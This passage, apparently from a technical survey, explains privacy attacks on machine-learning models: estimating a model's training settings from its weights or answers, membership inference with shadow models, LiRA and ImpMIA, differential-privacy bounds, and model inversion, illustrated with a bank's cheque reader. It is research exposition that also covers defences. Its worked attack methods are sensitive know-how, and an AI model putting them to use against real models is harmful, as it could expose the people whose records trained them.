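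Wang and Gong found this difference in experiments on a diabetes dataset with 442 records. Rounding to one decimal place multiplied the error in λ̂ by 10¹¹ for ridge regression, but by only 100 for LASSO, which is the same method with an L1 penalty. Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because ridge regression started from an error of almost zero. The error remaining after rounding is a fairer measure, and for LASSO it was still below about 0.1%. The error function also matters, since rounding multiplied the error by between 100 and a million for three classifiers with the same L2 penalty.

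Rounding changed the models' test performance by less than 2%, but it didn't stop customers from saving money. When the service rounded its weights to one decimal place, the train-steal-retrain strategy needed a 10% sample rather than 1%, but it was still 6 times faster than full training, with almost no loss of accuracy. A rough estimate of λ is good enough because small changes in λ usually have little effect on a model's accuracy.

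An attacker can also often correct the error by guessing how the owner chose λ. Many owners try only powers of ten, as Wang and Gong did in their tests, so an attacker who calculates 1.10 would conclude that the true value was 1. Rounding hides λ from this attacker only if it makes the estimate wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Whether the formula works for deep networks

Wang and Gong tested no network with more than one hidden layer, and the survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes such attacks as limited to simple algorithms and simple neural networks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* attributes the difficulty with deep networks to equations that are hard to set up and solve. That is true when the attacker is solving for the weights. But if the attacker already has the weights, each equation is still linear in λ, and standard software can calculate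 b for a network of any depth in one pass through the training data.

The main difficulty is that the formula assumes training ended at a minimum of a known objective, which is often untrue for modern networks. The following arguments are deductions from the formula and from how these networks learn, not experimental results.

Suppose the total gradient at the final weights is r instead of zero, so that b + λa = r. Substituting this into the formula gives

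λ̂ = λ − (aᵀr) / (aᵀa)

Any leftover gradient that lines up with the penalty gradient therefore goes straight into the estimate.

Early stopping leaves such a gradient. Owners often stop training when performance on separate test data stops improving, because further training would make the network memorise its examples. In the example with four training records, suppose the owner uses no penalty, starts with both weights at zero and stops after three steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The weights are then 0.875 and 0.732, and the formula gives λ̂ ≈ 1.28, although the true value is 0. Early stopping keeps the weights small, much as a penalty does, so an attacker can't use the formula to distinguish the two.

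Noisy optimisation adds a random error to the estimate of λ. Deep networks usually learn from small batches of records, and each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights move around a minimum instead of settling on it. This matters more when λ is small. With λ = 0.0001, the gradient of an L2 penalty on a weight of 0.05 is only 0.00001, and a leftover gradient of that size can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Combining thousands of weights partly cancels these random errors but doesn't remove the bias from early stopping.

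Data augmentation changes the training set, so an attacker who calculates b on the original images uses the wrong gradient. An owner who randomly shifts, rotates or recolours the images during training minimises the average error over all those variants. The attacker could also average over many random variants, but they would have to know how the owner generated them. Dropout creates the same problem, because the owner minimised the error of a network with parts switched off at random.

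Normalisation layers cause a more fundamental failure. Such a layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so doubling all the weights that feed into it leaves the network's answers the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the calculation. The training error therefore doesn't change when the weights w of that layer grow or shrink together, and this means that

wᵀb = 0

For an L2 penalty, a = 2w, so aᵀb is zero as well and the formula returns λ̂ = 0 whatever the true value. The owner's training can't have reached a minimum for these weights, because shrinking them always reduces the penalty without increasing the loss on the training data. The attacker would have to use other weights. The last layer is a natural choice because it usually has no normalisation after it, and Wang and Gong also used it.

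The fifth problem is that many owners no longer add a penalty to the training error. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, shrinks the weights in a separate step known as decoupled weight decay. *Physics-integrated neural network modeling*, a study of liquids stored at very low temperatures, gives the update rule. In simplified notation, *Physics-integrated neural network modeling of heat and mass transfer* (2026) changes each weight by

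−η × [m / (s + ε) + λw]

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, s measures that gradient's typical size, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay term λw sits outside the division. When the weights settle, the bracket averages about zero, so

m ≈ −λ(s + ε)w

Each weight therefore has its own effective penalty, which depends on how much its gradient varied during training. For two weights that both equal 1, one with s = 0.1 and the other with s = 0.01, Wang and Gong's formula with a = w would return 0.055 × λ, about one-eighteenth of the right value. The attacker could correct for this if they knew s for every weight. The optimiser stores these values during training, but an owner has no reason to release them with the finished model.

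Even a correct estimate of λ is less useful to the attacker if the network was trained with AdamW. AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction η × λ at every step, where η is the learning rate, so the effect of λ depends on η. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), which examines how well settings carry over from small models to large ones, adjusts η × λ as networks get wider, rather than λ alone.

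These complications often occur together. The study of cold liquids, for example, used AdamW with a decay of 0.0001, dropout of 10% and random noise in the training data. An attacker with the weights and training data of such a network could still retrain it with different values of λ and see which value produces weights of a similar size. This would require the architecture, the other settings and a full training run for each value.

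### Reading settings from the weights

The optimiser, the batch size and the dropout rate have no equation like b + λa = 0, because none of them multiplies a separate term in the objective. Wang and Gong left these settings to future work. Other researchers have approached them statistically, by training many networks with known settings and training a classifier to recognise the traces each setting leaves.

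Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, looked for these traces in the weights. They trained 16,000 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings on five datasets of small images. About 3,000 of these classifiers shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. The researchers put each one's weights into a single list and trained a deep network to predict a setting from that list.

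The classifier predicted which of four batch sizes (25% accuracy by guessing), three optimisers (33%) and four ways of setting the initial weights (25%) the owner had used, and whether the owner had used data augmentation (50%). Eilertsen and colleagues report fairly high accuracy for all except batch size. The learning rate also varied between networks, but they didn't try to predict it.

A much simpler classifier did almost as well for some settings. It used 480 summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of each type of weight in each layer. The clearest signs of the optimiser were in the offsets of the convolutional layers.

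These networks all had normalisation layers and dropout, and their training stopped early. Any of these could make Wang and Gong's formula fail, but the classifiers still worked because the attacker's example networks were built and trained the same way. The classifiers also don't need the target's training data. But Eilertsen and colleagues didn't vary the dropout rate or λ, so their results don't show whether either can be inferred from the weights.

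The architecture mattered less than one might expect. In a second experiment, the networks had between 6 and 10 layers of varying sizes, and the classifier received only 5,000 consecutive weights from an unknown position, on average about 5% of a network's weights. It still performed well compared with the first classifier, although it was trained on more networks. The initial weights were the easiest setting to recognise, because training never completely erased their pattern.

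In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) developed a compact summary of a network's weights that works for any layout. They divided the list of weights into 32 sections and counted how many weights in each section fell into each of 32 ranges of values, which gave 1,024 numbers. A simple classifier predicted the optimiser, batch size and initialisation better from this summary than from the alternatives they tried. An attacker who had a file of weights but no description of the layout could use the same method, provided the layers were stored in order.

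Data for training a classifier to predict λ already exists. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) released 120,000 networks that differ in L2 strength, dropout rate, optimiser and learning rate. The paper used them to predict each network's accuracy rather than its training settings. Each network has only 4,970 weights, and the best ones reach 56% accuracy on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, far below what a useful classifier achieves.

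It's unclear how well these methods apply to large models. An attacker would have to train thousands of models similar to the target, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but a prohibitive amount for a large language model. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* finds traces in language models of the data used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), but not of the settings. *(A)iSpy* (2026) does get training settings out of language models, but it relies on tampered training software that hides them in the weights.

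### Reading settings from the answers

An attacker who can only query the model can use the same statistical approach. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) used its 10,000 candidate networks to predict training settings as well as the architecture. Like the cheque reader, the networks read handwritten digits. They differed in architecture, optimiser, batch size, dropout and training data. The researchers discarded the inaccurate networks and combined some of the others into groups that vote, giving them 11,282 models. They trained their classifier on 5,000 of these and used 1,000 as targets.

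The basic version of the attack sends the same 100 images of digits to every model. Each model returns ten scores per image, and the classifier learns to predict the model's settings from these 1,000 numbers. A stronger version also adjusts the images so that the scores reveal as much as possible about the settings. These images don't look like ordinary digits, so a service that checks its inputs might detect them.

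The results depended heavily on how much of each answer the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees for 100 images | Whether the owner used dropout | Which of three optimisers | Which of three batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Most likely digit | 56.9% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| Least likely digit | 80.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Ranking of all ten digits | 93.8% | 65.3% | 47.0% |
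| All ten scores | 94.6% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| All ten scores, with adjusted images | 95.8% | 79.3% | 54.3% |

If the bank returned only the most likely digit, an attacker with ordinary images would infer the training settings barely better than chance, because all accurate digit readers give nearly the same answers to such images. The lower-ranked digits reveal more about training because models differ in which wrong digits they give higher scores. Networks trained with dropout gave particularly distinctive scores.

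Batch size was hard to predict from the answers, and even the best version was wrong almost half the time. Eilertsen and colleagues also found it hard to predict from the weights. Oh and colleagues trained every network with the same learning rate and didn't try to predict λ.

The figures in the table may be somewhat too high. Unterthiner and colleagues warn that such tests can be misleading if some target networks differ from training examples only in their random starting point. Oh and colleagues drew their 10,000 networks from 18,144 combinations of settings and divided them at random, so some targets had nearly the same settings as a training example.

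They also ran harder tests in which the targets differed systematically from the examples. In one, the attacker's networks used two of the optimisers and the two smaller batch sizes, while the targets used the third optimiser and the largest batch size. The strongest version kept 70% of its advantage over chance, averaged over the properties that both groups shared. However, this kind of classifier can't identify an optimiser that none of its examples used.

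In another of these tests, the attacker's networks had two or three layers of each type and the targets had four. The strongest version kept 81% of its advantage over chance. An attacker who had stolen the architecture could avoid that loss by training networks with the right number of layers. The 81% is an average that covers architectural details and training data as well as training settings, so it doesn't show how much the optimiser or batch size predictions alone would improve.

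The saving in effort could be larger. An attacker who knows the architecture has to consider only dropout, the optimiser, the batch size and the choice of training data, which reduces the 18,144 combinations to 126. At five minutes per network, training one example of each would take less than 11 hours on a single graphics processor. The classifier would need several examples of each combination, but probably far fewer networks in total than the thousands that Oh and colleagues used.

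More recent work suggests that an attacker may not need the true settings. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers made by fine-tuning a large public network on private data. The attacker has data of the same kind and knows the range of plausible settings. The attacker trains models with various settings, compares their scores with the target's, and keeps the settings that give the most similar distribution of scores. The settings with the highest test accuracy are a worse choice, because two equally accurate models can respond very differently to the same record.

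This search can be useful without finding the settings the owner actually used. As the early-stopping example showed, a model trained without a penalty can look as if it was trained with one, and either way of training might produce a realistic imitation. For membership inference, the settings that Pradhan and colleagues' method selected worked almost as well as the true ones.

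## Inferring whether a record was in the training set

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker already has the record, so they don't recover any new image or text, but whether it was in the training set can still be sensitive. If the bank trained its cheque reader only on its customers' cheques, a cheque's membership reveals that its writer banks there. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease being studied.

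Membership attacks work because training reduces a model's error on its training records in particular. So the model tends to give the correct label a higher score on those records than on similar records outside the training set. The Information Revelation Attack uses a published synthetic dataset, but most membership attacks need only the target model's scores.

The architecture of the cheque reader is the same whether or not a particular cheque was in the training set, so stealing the architecture can help the attacker only indirectly, by making their shadow models behave more like the target.

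### The guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training set. On tails, they pick a new record from the same population.
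3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label. They can query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the coin landed on heads.

In most attacks, the attacker calculates a score for each record and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer "member" guesses, and fewer of them are wrong.

Researchers used to report the share of an attacker's guesses that were right, but this can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both are right 50.05% of the time overall, but the first reveals for certain whether a few people's records were in the training set, while the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

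They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, this attack guessed correctly in about 60% of games. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% of the guesses were right. A low error often just means an image is easy to classify.

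Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. A low false-positive rate matters even more outside the game, where members are usually a small minority. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. An attacker who flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members wins 60% of games, but would make 600 correct accusations and 39,600 false ones. One who identifies 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make 50 correct accusations and 99 false ones. About two-thirds of those accusations are still wrong, which is why some researchers also test rates as low as 0.001%.

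### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in 2017. The attacker trains several shadow models on random samples of data similar to the target's training data. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict, from a shadow model's scores for a record, whether that record was in the shadow model's training set, and applies the classifier to the target's scores.

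When Carlini and colleagues ran a version of this attack on CIFAR-10, it identified only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack's main weakness is that its classifier doesn't account for how hard each record is to classify. A high score for a clear photograph of a truck is weak evidence of membership, because almost any model would give it one, but the same score for a blurred photograph would be strong evidence.

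Carlini and colleagues' own likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of their data, so that about half of the models have trained on the record and half have not.
2. They query each shadow model on the record and note its confidence p, the score between 0 and 1 for the correct label. They rescale it to log(p / (1 − p)).
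3. They fit one normal curve to the rescaled scores of the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores of the models that didn't.
4. They query the target on the record and rescale its confidence in the same way.
5. They divide the height of the member curve at this score by the height of the non-member curve. A large ratio is evidence of membership.

The rescaling spreads out confidences close to 1. For example, 0.99 becomes about 4.6 and 0.999 becomes about 6.9. The rescaled scores roughly follow a normal curve, so the attacker only has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each group. The curve also lets them estimate how often a non-member would get an extremely high score, which they could not do reliably by counting cases among a few hundred models.

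Take one of the cheques. Suppose the rescaled scores average 6 for shadow models that trained on it and 4 for those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target returns a confidence of 98.9%, which becomes 4.5. The ratio is

exp(−(4.5 − 6)² / 2) / exp(−(4.5 − 4)² / 2) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

This score is almost three times as likely for a non-member, so the attacker doesn't accuse.

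A ratio slightly above 1 is also too weak to conclude that the cheque was in the training set. The two curves cross at a score of 5, where the ratio is 1, and 16% of models not trained on the cheque would score higher. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the attacker must require a score above 7.09, where the ratio is about 65. Only 14% of models trained on the cheque would score that high.

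At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA with 256 shadow models identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each shadow model took about six minutes to train, so all 256 took around 26 hours. Using more than 64 models brought only small improvements.

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much each part of the attack contributed on CIFAR-10. Adjusting for each record's difficulty raised the true-positive rate from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling the scores and fitting the curves raised it to 5.6%. The remaining gain came from also querying the target on mirrored and shifted copies of each image, which helped because the owner had used such copies in training.

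An attacker can save time with an offline version, which uses only shadow models not trained on the record. The attacker can train these models before knowing which records to test, then infer that a record was in the training set if the target's score is improbably high for a non-member. This version identified 7.1% of members in the same test.

The risk is much greater for unusual records. When Carlini and colleagues added images with wrong labels to the training set, these were far easier to detect as training members than ordinary images. In the bank's case, a customer with peculiar handwriting would probably be more exposed than one whose digits look typical.

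### What happens when the shadow models don't match

LiRA depends on the shadow models scoring records much as the target would. Suppose the cheque was not in the training set and the curves with means of 6 and 4 correctly describe the target. But this time the attacker has the wrong architecture, and their shadow models are less confident, with means of 5 and 3. The target's score is still 4.5, but the ratio becomes

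exp(−(4.5 − 5)² / 2) / exp(−(4.5 − 3)² / 2) = e ≈ 2.7

An attacker who chooses the more likely explanation now wrongly concludes that the record was in the training set. If the shadow models had been more confident than the target, the attacker would have missed members instead.

A strict threshold doesn't solve this problem. Based on the wrong curves, the attacker would expect a threshold of 6.09 to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate would be 1.8%, which is 18 times as high.

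If every record had the same pair of curves and the same shift, the attacker would still rank the records correctly, and only the threshold would be wrong. The ranking gets worse when the shift varies between records, for instance because a particular style of handwriting is harder for one architecture than for another. Published true-positive rates usually reflect only errors in the ranking. As Jebreel and colleagues point out, researchers usually set the threshold using the target's known members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do. Knowing the architecture may therefore help an attacker somewhat more than the published comparisons suggest.

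### How much the architecture adds

Carlini and colleagues trained target and shadow models with six architectures, three plain convolutional networks and three wide ResNets. LiRA worked best when the shadow models had the same architecture as the target, but it did almost as well when they had a different architecture from the same family.

They then attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that someone else had trained. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 5% of a ResNet-34's members when the shadow models were also ResNet-34s, and 4% when they were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. In the example with 1,000 members among 100,000 people, the stolen architecture would raise correct accusations from 40 to 50, with 99 false accusations either way. However, the attacker had the target's training code and the same collection of images, which may have partly made up for using the wrong architecture.

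In the tests with their own targets, the choice of optimiser also had little effect. Guessing the data augmentation correctly mattered most, partly because the attacker also uses that guess to choose which altered images to query. A stolen architecture doesn't reveal how the owner augmented the data.

The attack can weaken more when the attacker picks the wrong architecture family. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, repeated the comparison with plain convolutional networks and wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mismatches within a family generally did little harm, while larger ones could weaken the attack considerably. They used only four shadow models for each comparison, so the individual results are imprecise. They also report that LiRA performs well when the shadow models are at least as complex as the target and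 much worse when they are simpler. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a large network, if the attacker has the compute to train many copies of it.

Pradhan and colleagues found a far greater loss with the wrong architecture, as the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%. An attack that had identified 10% of members would identify only about 0.7%.

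This result comes from fine-tuned models in which the owner froze the public network's weights and trained only a new last layer on the private images. Pradhan and colleagues mainly used two public networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which process images very differently. An attacker who starts from the wrong public network also has the wrong frozen weights, so the last layers of their shadow models receive entirely different inputs from the target's. The 93% therefore measures the benefit of knowing which public network the owner used, rather than the layout alone. A stolen architecture can reveal this if it matches a public network whose weights the attacker can download.

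The gain from knowing the architecture depends on what the attacker would otherwise have guessed. An attacker who would have picked a ResNet anyway gains about one percentage point from learning that the target is a ResNet-34. If the target is a fine-tuned model, the attacker may need to identify the right public network for LiRA to work at all, though they might find it by trying a few popular ones.

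Other attacks don't use the architecture. Bertran and colleagues' quantile regression attack replaces the shadow models with one network, which can have any architecture. The attacker queries the target on records known to be outside its training set and notes the scores. They then train their network to predict, for each record, a score that the target would exceed only 0.1% of the time if the record were a non-member. For the cheque with means of 6 and 4, the ideal prediction would be 7.09. Training penalises a prediction that is too low 999 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the predictions up to the 0.1% threshold. The attacker infers that a record was in the training set if the target's actual score exceeds the prediction.

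Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the quantile attack identified about 28% of members by the reported figures, compared with 8% for LiRA with eight shadow models, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, it identified only about 0.6%, compared with almost 10% for LiRA. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the 25,000 available images were too few to train the prediction network well. An attacker with plenty of data may therefore not need the architecture, especially if the target is so large that training many shadow models would take too much compute.

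### Other things the attacker has to get right

Training settings can matter as much as the architecture. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiments, one attacker knew the architecture but not the training settings, and chose the settings that gave the most accurate shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attacker achieved only 25% of the true-positive rate of an attacker who knew the real settings.

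To avoid this loss by matching the target's scores instead, the attacker fits a normal curve to those scores on a dataset and another to a candidate shadow model's scores. The measure of mismatch is

½ × [d² / s² + t² / s² − ln(t² / s²) − 1]

where d is the difference between the two means, t is the standard deviation of the target's scores and s is that of the shadow model's. The result is 0 for a perfect match. If the shadow model's scores are one unit too low on average and both standard deviations are 1, the result is 0.5.

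Pradhan and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to train at least about 1,000 shadow models for this search, compared with 256 for LiRA. They varied mainly the learning rate and batch size, and the search could become harder if more settings were unknown. An attacker could plausibly use the same measure to choose between architectures, which would make stealing one less useful.

LiRA's success also depends on where the attacker's data come from. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked just as well when the attacker's images didn't overlap with the target's training set, as long as both came from the same source. It worked less well when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker used ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of objects.

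Even with a matching architecture, LiRA is much weaker against models whose owners have taken care to prevent overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
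| With these measures, starting from a public network | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The three measures against overfitting made the attack harder without reducing accuracy: dropout, more varied data augmentation and a stronger penalty on large weights.

Jebreel and colleagues also had the attacker choose the threshold using only the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of the candidates were members, an average of 51% of accusations were correct for the first type of model, 22% for the second and 5% for the third. At these rates, accused people can plausibly deny that their data were in the training set.

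Which images LiRA flagged as training data also depended heavily on chance. Jebreel and colleagues ran the whole attack 12 times, changing only the random starting point. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in all 12 runs. The overall ranking of images by vulnerability was more stable.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, that the vulnerability of fine-tuned models falls as a power law with the number of training examples. Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only 50 or 100 images per class, so the true-positive rates in their experiments may be higher than for models trained on more data.

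### Finding members from the weights

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, tested LiRA when the attacker lacks several kinds of information that most experiments provide. They did not vary the architecture of the shadow models. Instead, they removed the following:

- **Training settings.** The shadow models used twice the target's batch size, a tenth of its learning rate, ten times its weight decay and a quarter as many passes through the data.
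- **Data distribution.** The attacker had a pool of 50,000 candidate images, of which 20,000 came from a different source than the target's training data.
- **Share of members.** The attacker assumed that half of a pool of 80,000 candidates were members, when the true number was 25,000.

The table shows the share of members identified on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It also includes Golbari and colleagues' own attack, ImpMIA, which doesn't use shadow models:

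| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Data distribution | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| Share of members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA's true-positive rate fell by 70% when all three were missing. The unfamiliar data reduced it more than any other single change. Wrong settings reduced it by about a quarter, but the attacker's guesses were far from the real values. An attacker who matched the target's scores, as Pradhan and colleagues did, might lose less.

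ImpMIA looks for members in the weights themselves, and the idea behind it follows from the equation used to infer λ. At a minimum with an L2 penalty, b + λa = 0 and a = 2w, so

w = −b / (2λ)

The gradient b is a sum with one term per training record. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients from the training records, and records outside the training set contribute nothing.

The ridge regression with four records shows how this works. In that model, the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights is just the record's two features. With λ = 1, the weights were 5/6 and 1, and

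(5/6, 1) = 1/3 × (2, 0) + 1/6 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1)

Each coefficient is the model's prediction error on that record, divided by λ. The model predicts record 3 exactly, so record 3 has a coefficient of zero and contributes nothing to the weights. Records 3 and 4 have the same features, so an attacker who didn't know the labels couldn't tell which one contributed the last term.

For a classifier, Golbari and colleagues write the weights as

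w = μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂ + …

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i's margin. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The coefficient μᵢ measures how much the record contributed to the weights. Earlier theoretical work proved that the weights of certain ReLU networks approach this form, up to an overall scale, when training continues long after the network classifies every training record correctly. No coefficient is negative, and only the records with the smallest margin have coefficients above zero.

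The attacker has the target's weights and a pool of labelled candidates that includes the training set or much of it. They can calculate g for every candidate, so only the coefficients are unknown. Each weight gives one equation. If there are more weights than candidates and no candidate's gradient is a linear combination of the others, at most one set of coefficients satisfies all the equations.

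The theory holds only approximately in practice, so the attacker looks for the best fit. They discard candidates that the target misclassifies, then divide its weights into blocks of about 150,000. For each block, they search for coefficients that make the weighted sum point in nearly the same direction as the target's weights. Candidates with large coefficients across many blocks are probably members. The attack took 12 to 16 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 48 hours to train 256 shadow models.

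ImpMIA did better than LiRA when the attacker had none of the three kinds of information. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 2.76% of members on CIFAR-10 and 14.86% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.55% and 7.90% for LiRA. When the attacker had all three, LiRA did better, identifying 5.28% and 24.26%, compared with 1.48% and 9.66% for ImpMIA.

ImpMIA's result on CINIC-10 rose from 3.67% to 5.32% when the attacker had less information, but the two tests allowed different numbers of false accusations. A false-positive rate of 0.01% allows two among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000. When no false accusations were allowed, the results were almost the same, at 2.28% and 2.47%, so the rise doesn't show that missing information helps the attack.

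ImpMIA works best when the candidate pool includes most of the training set. When the pool contained only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ImpMIA's advantage disappeared: it identified 3.01% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.98% for LiRA.

Someone who has stolen only the architecture can't use ImpMIA, because they have neither the target's weights nor its gradients, and they can't use a copy trained on the target's outputs instead. The attack mainly threatens models whose weights are public, and the architecture of those models is public too.

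Weights may help in other ways. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2025) disputes earlier claims that an attacker can carry out the best possible membership attack without seeing inside the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits membership inference whatever the attacker knows. The owner adds randomness to training so that no single record has much influence on the resulting model. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one record and any set of possible trained models, the probability of getting a model in that set from one training set is at most e^ε times the probability from the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection.

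This definition directly limits the attacker's success. Consider all the models that would lead the attacker to accuse a particular person. If the person's record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most about 0.74% of members, plus δ, which is typically tiny. This limit applies even if the attacker has the architecture, the weights, the training settings and every other record in the training set.

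It also limits how confident the attacker can be. If δ is negligible, an accusation can raise the odds of membership by a factor of at most 7.39. Someone with a 1% chance of being a member before the attack would have at most about a 7% chance after it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. For ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the formula gives a limit above 100%, which has no effect. Pradhan and colleagues nevertheless found that training with ε = 8 was enough to defend against their attacks. But that result covers only the attacks they tested, and a better one might succeed.

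The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a customer has ten cheques in the training set, the bank has to apply the inequality ten times to cover them all. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the formula guarantees the customer no meaningful protection. The bank would have to limit each customer's influence rather than each cheque's.

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the owner calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the results and then adds random noise. The noise must be large enough to hide the contribution of any one record, and it makes each update to the weights less accurate. With more records in each batch, the same noise is smaller relative to the total, so networks trained on large datasets tend to lose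 less accuracy.

Private training can make a model much less accurate. Pradhan and colleagues describe a significant accuracy gap between private and ordinary training even on simple image tasks, and consider models trained privately from scratch unsuitable for real-world use. Privately fine-tuning a public network gives the best results, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Jebreel and colleagues add that private training takes substantially more computation, which also discourages owners from using it.

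Choosing the training settings can weaken the guarantee further. If an owner tries many settings on the private data, a strict calculation of ε has to count every run, even if the owner releases only the final model. Pradhan and colleagues tested whether this extra use of the data makes attacks easier by comparing models whose settings were chosen using the training data with models whose settings were chosen using separate data. They found no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the strict calculation overstates the additional risk, at least for attackers who see only the final model's scores.

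## Reconstructing training records and live inputs

Membership inference tests records that the attacker already has. Other attacks produce data that the attacker has never seen. Papers often describe all of these as recovering "the data", but they recover different things. Against the bank's cheque reader, model inversion would produce a typical handwritten 3, training-data reconstruction would produce a particular cheque from the training set, and input recovery would produce the cheque that the network is currently reading, which may not be in any training set.

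Authors don't always distinguish between these attacks. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) defines model inversion as inferring a person's hidden attributes from a model's output and the attributes the attacker already knows. But its example of "pure" model inversion is an attack that recovers live inputs from a chip's power consumption.

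### Typical images of a class

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its employees, with one class per person, and an attacker wants a picture of one employee, Anna. An attacker with the weights can start from a grey image, calculate how each pixel affects the network's score for Anna, change the pixels to raise that score, and repeat. An attacker who can only query the network can instead try small changes and keep the ones that raise the score.

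The resulting face need not match any photograph of Anna. A very simple recogniser might reduce each photograph to two numbers, the brightness of the left and right halves of the face, and give an image a higher score for Anna the closer it is to the average of her training photographs. Suppose she has two, (0.9, 0.3) with light from the left and (0.3, 0.9) with light from the right. The image with the highest score is their average, (0.6, 0.6), an evenly lit face that matches neither photograph. Photographs with values (0.8, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.7) would have produced the same average and therefore the same model, so an attacker could not tell from the model which pair the company used.

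Anna may still object, because the picture looks like her. How much model inversion reveals depends on what a class contains. *I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018) mentions an attack that reconstructed the faces of people enrolled in a recognition system, where each class was one person. If the classes were "glasses" and "no glasses", the reconstructed face would resemble nobody in particular. Similarly, a typical 3 from the cheque reader reveals nothing about any customer. But if Anna had only one training photograph, the average for her class would be that photograph, and model inversion would expose a real record.

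In the version that Joud and colleagues define, the attacker fills in a missing attribute. Suppose a model predicts a patient's dose of a medicine as 20 mg plus 10 mg for each copy of a gene variant. An attacker who knows that the model recommended 40 mg can infer that the patient has two copies. The attack requires only the model's answers, and it works equally well for patients who were never in the training set, because it relies on a general relationship between genes and doses.

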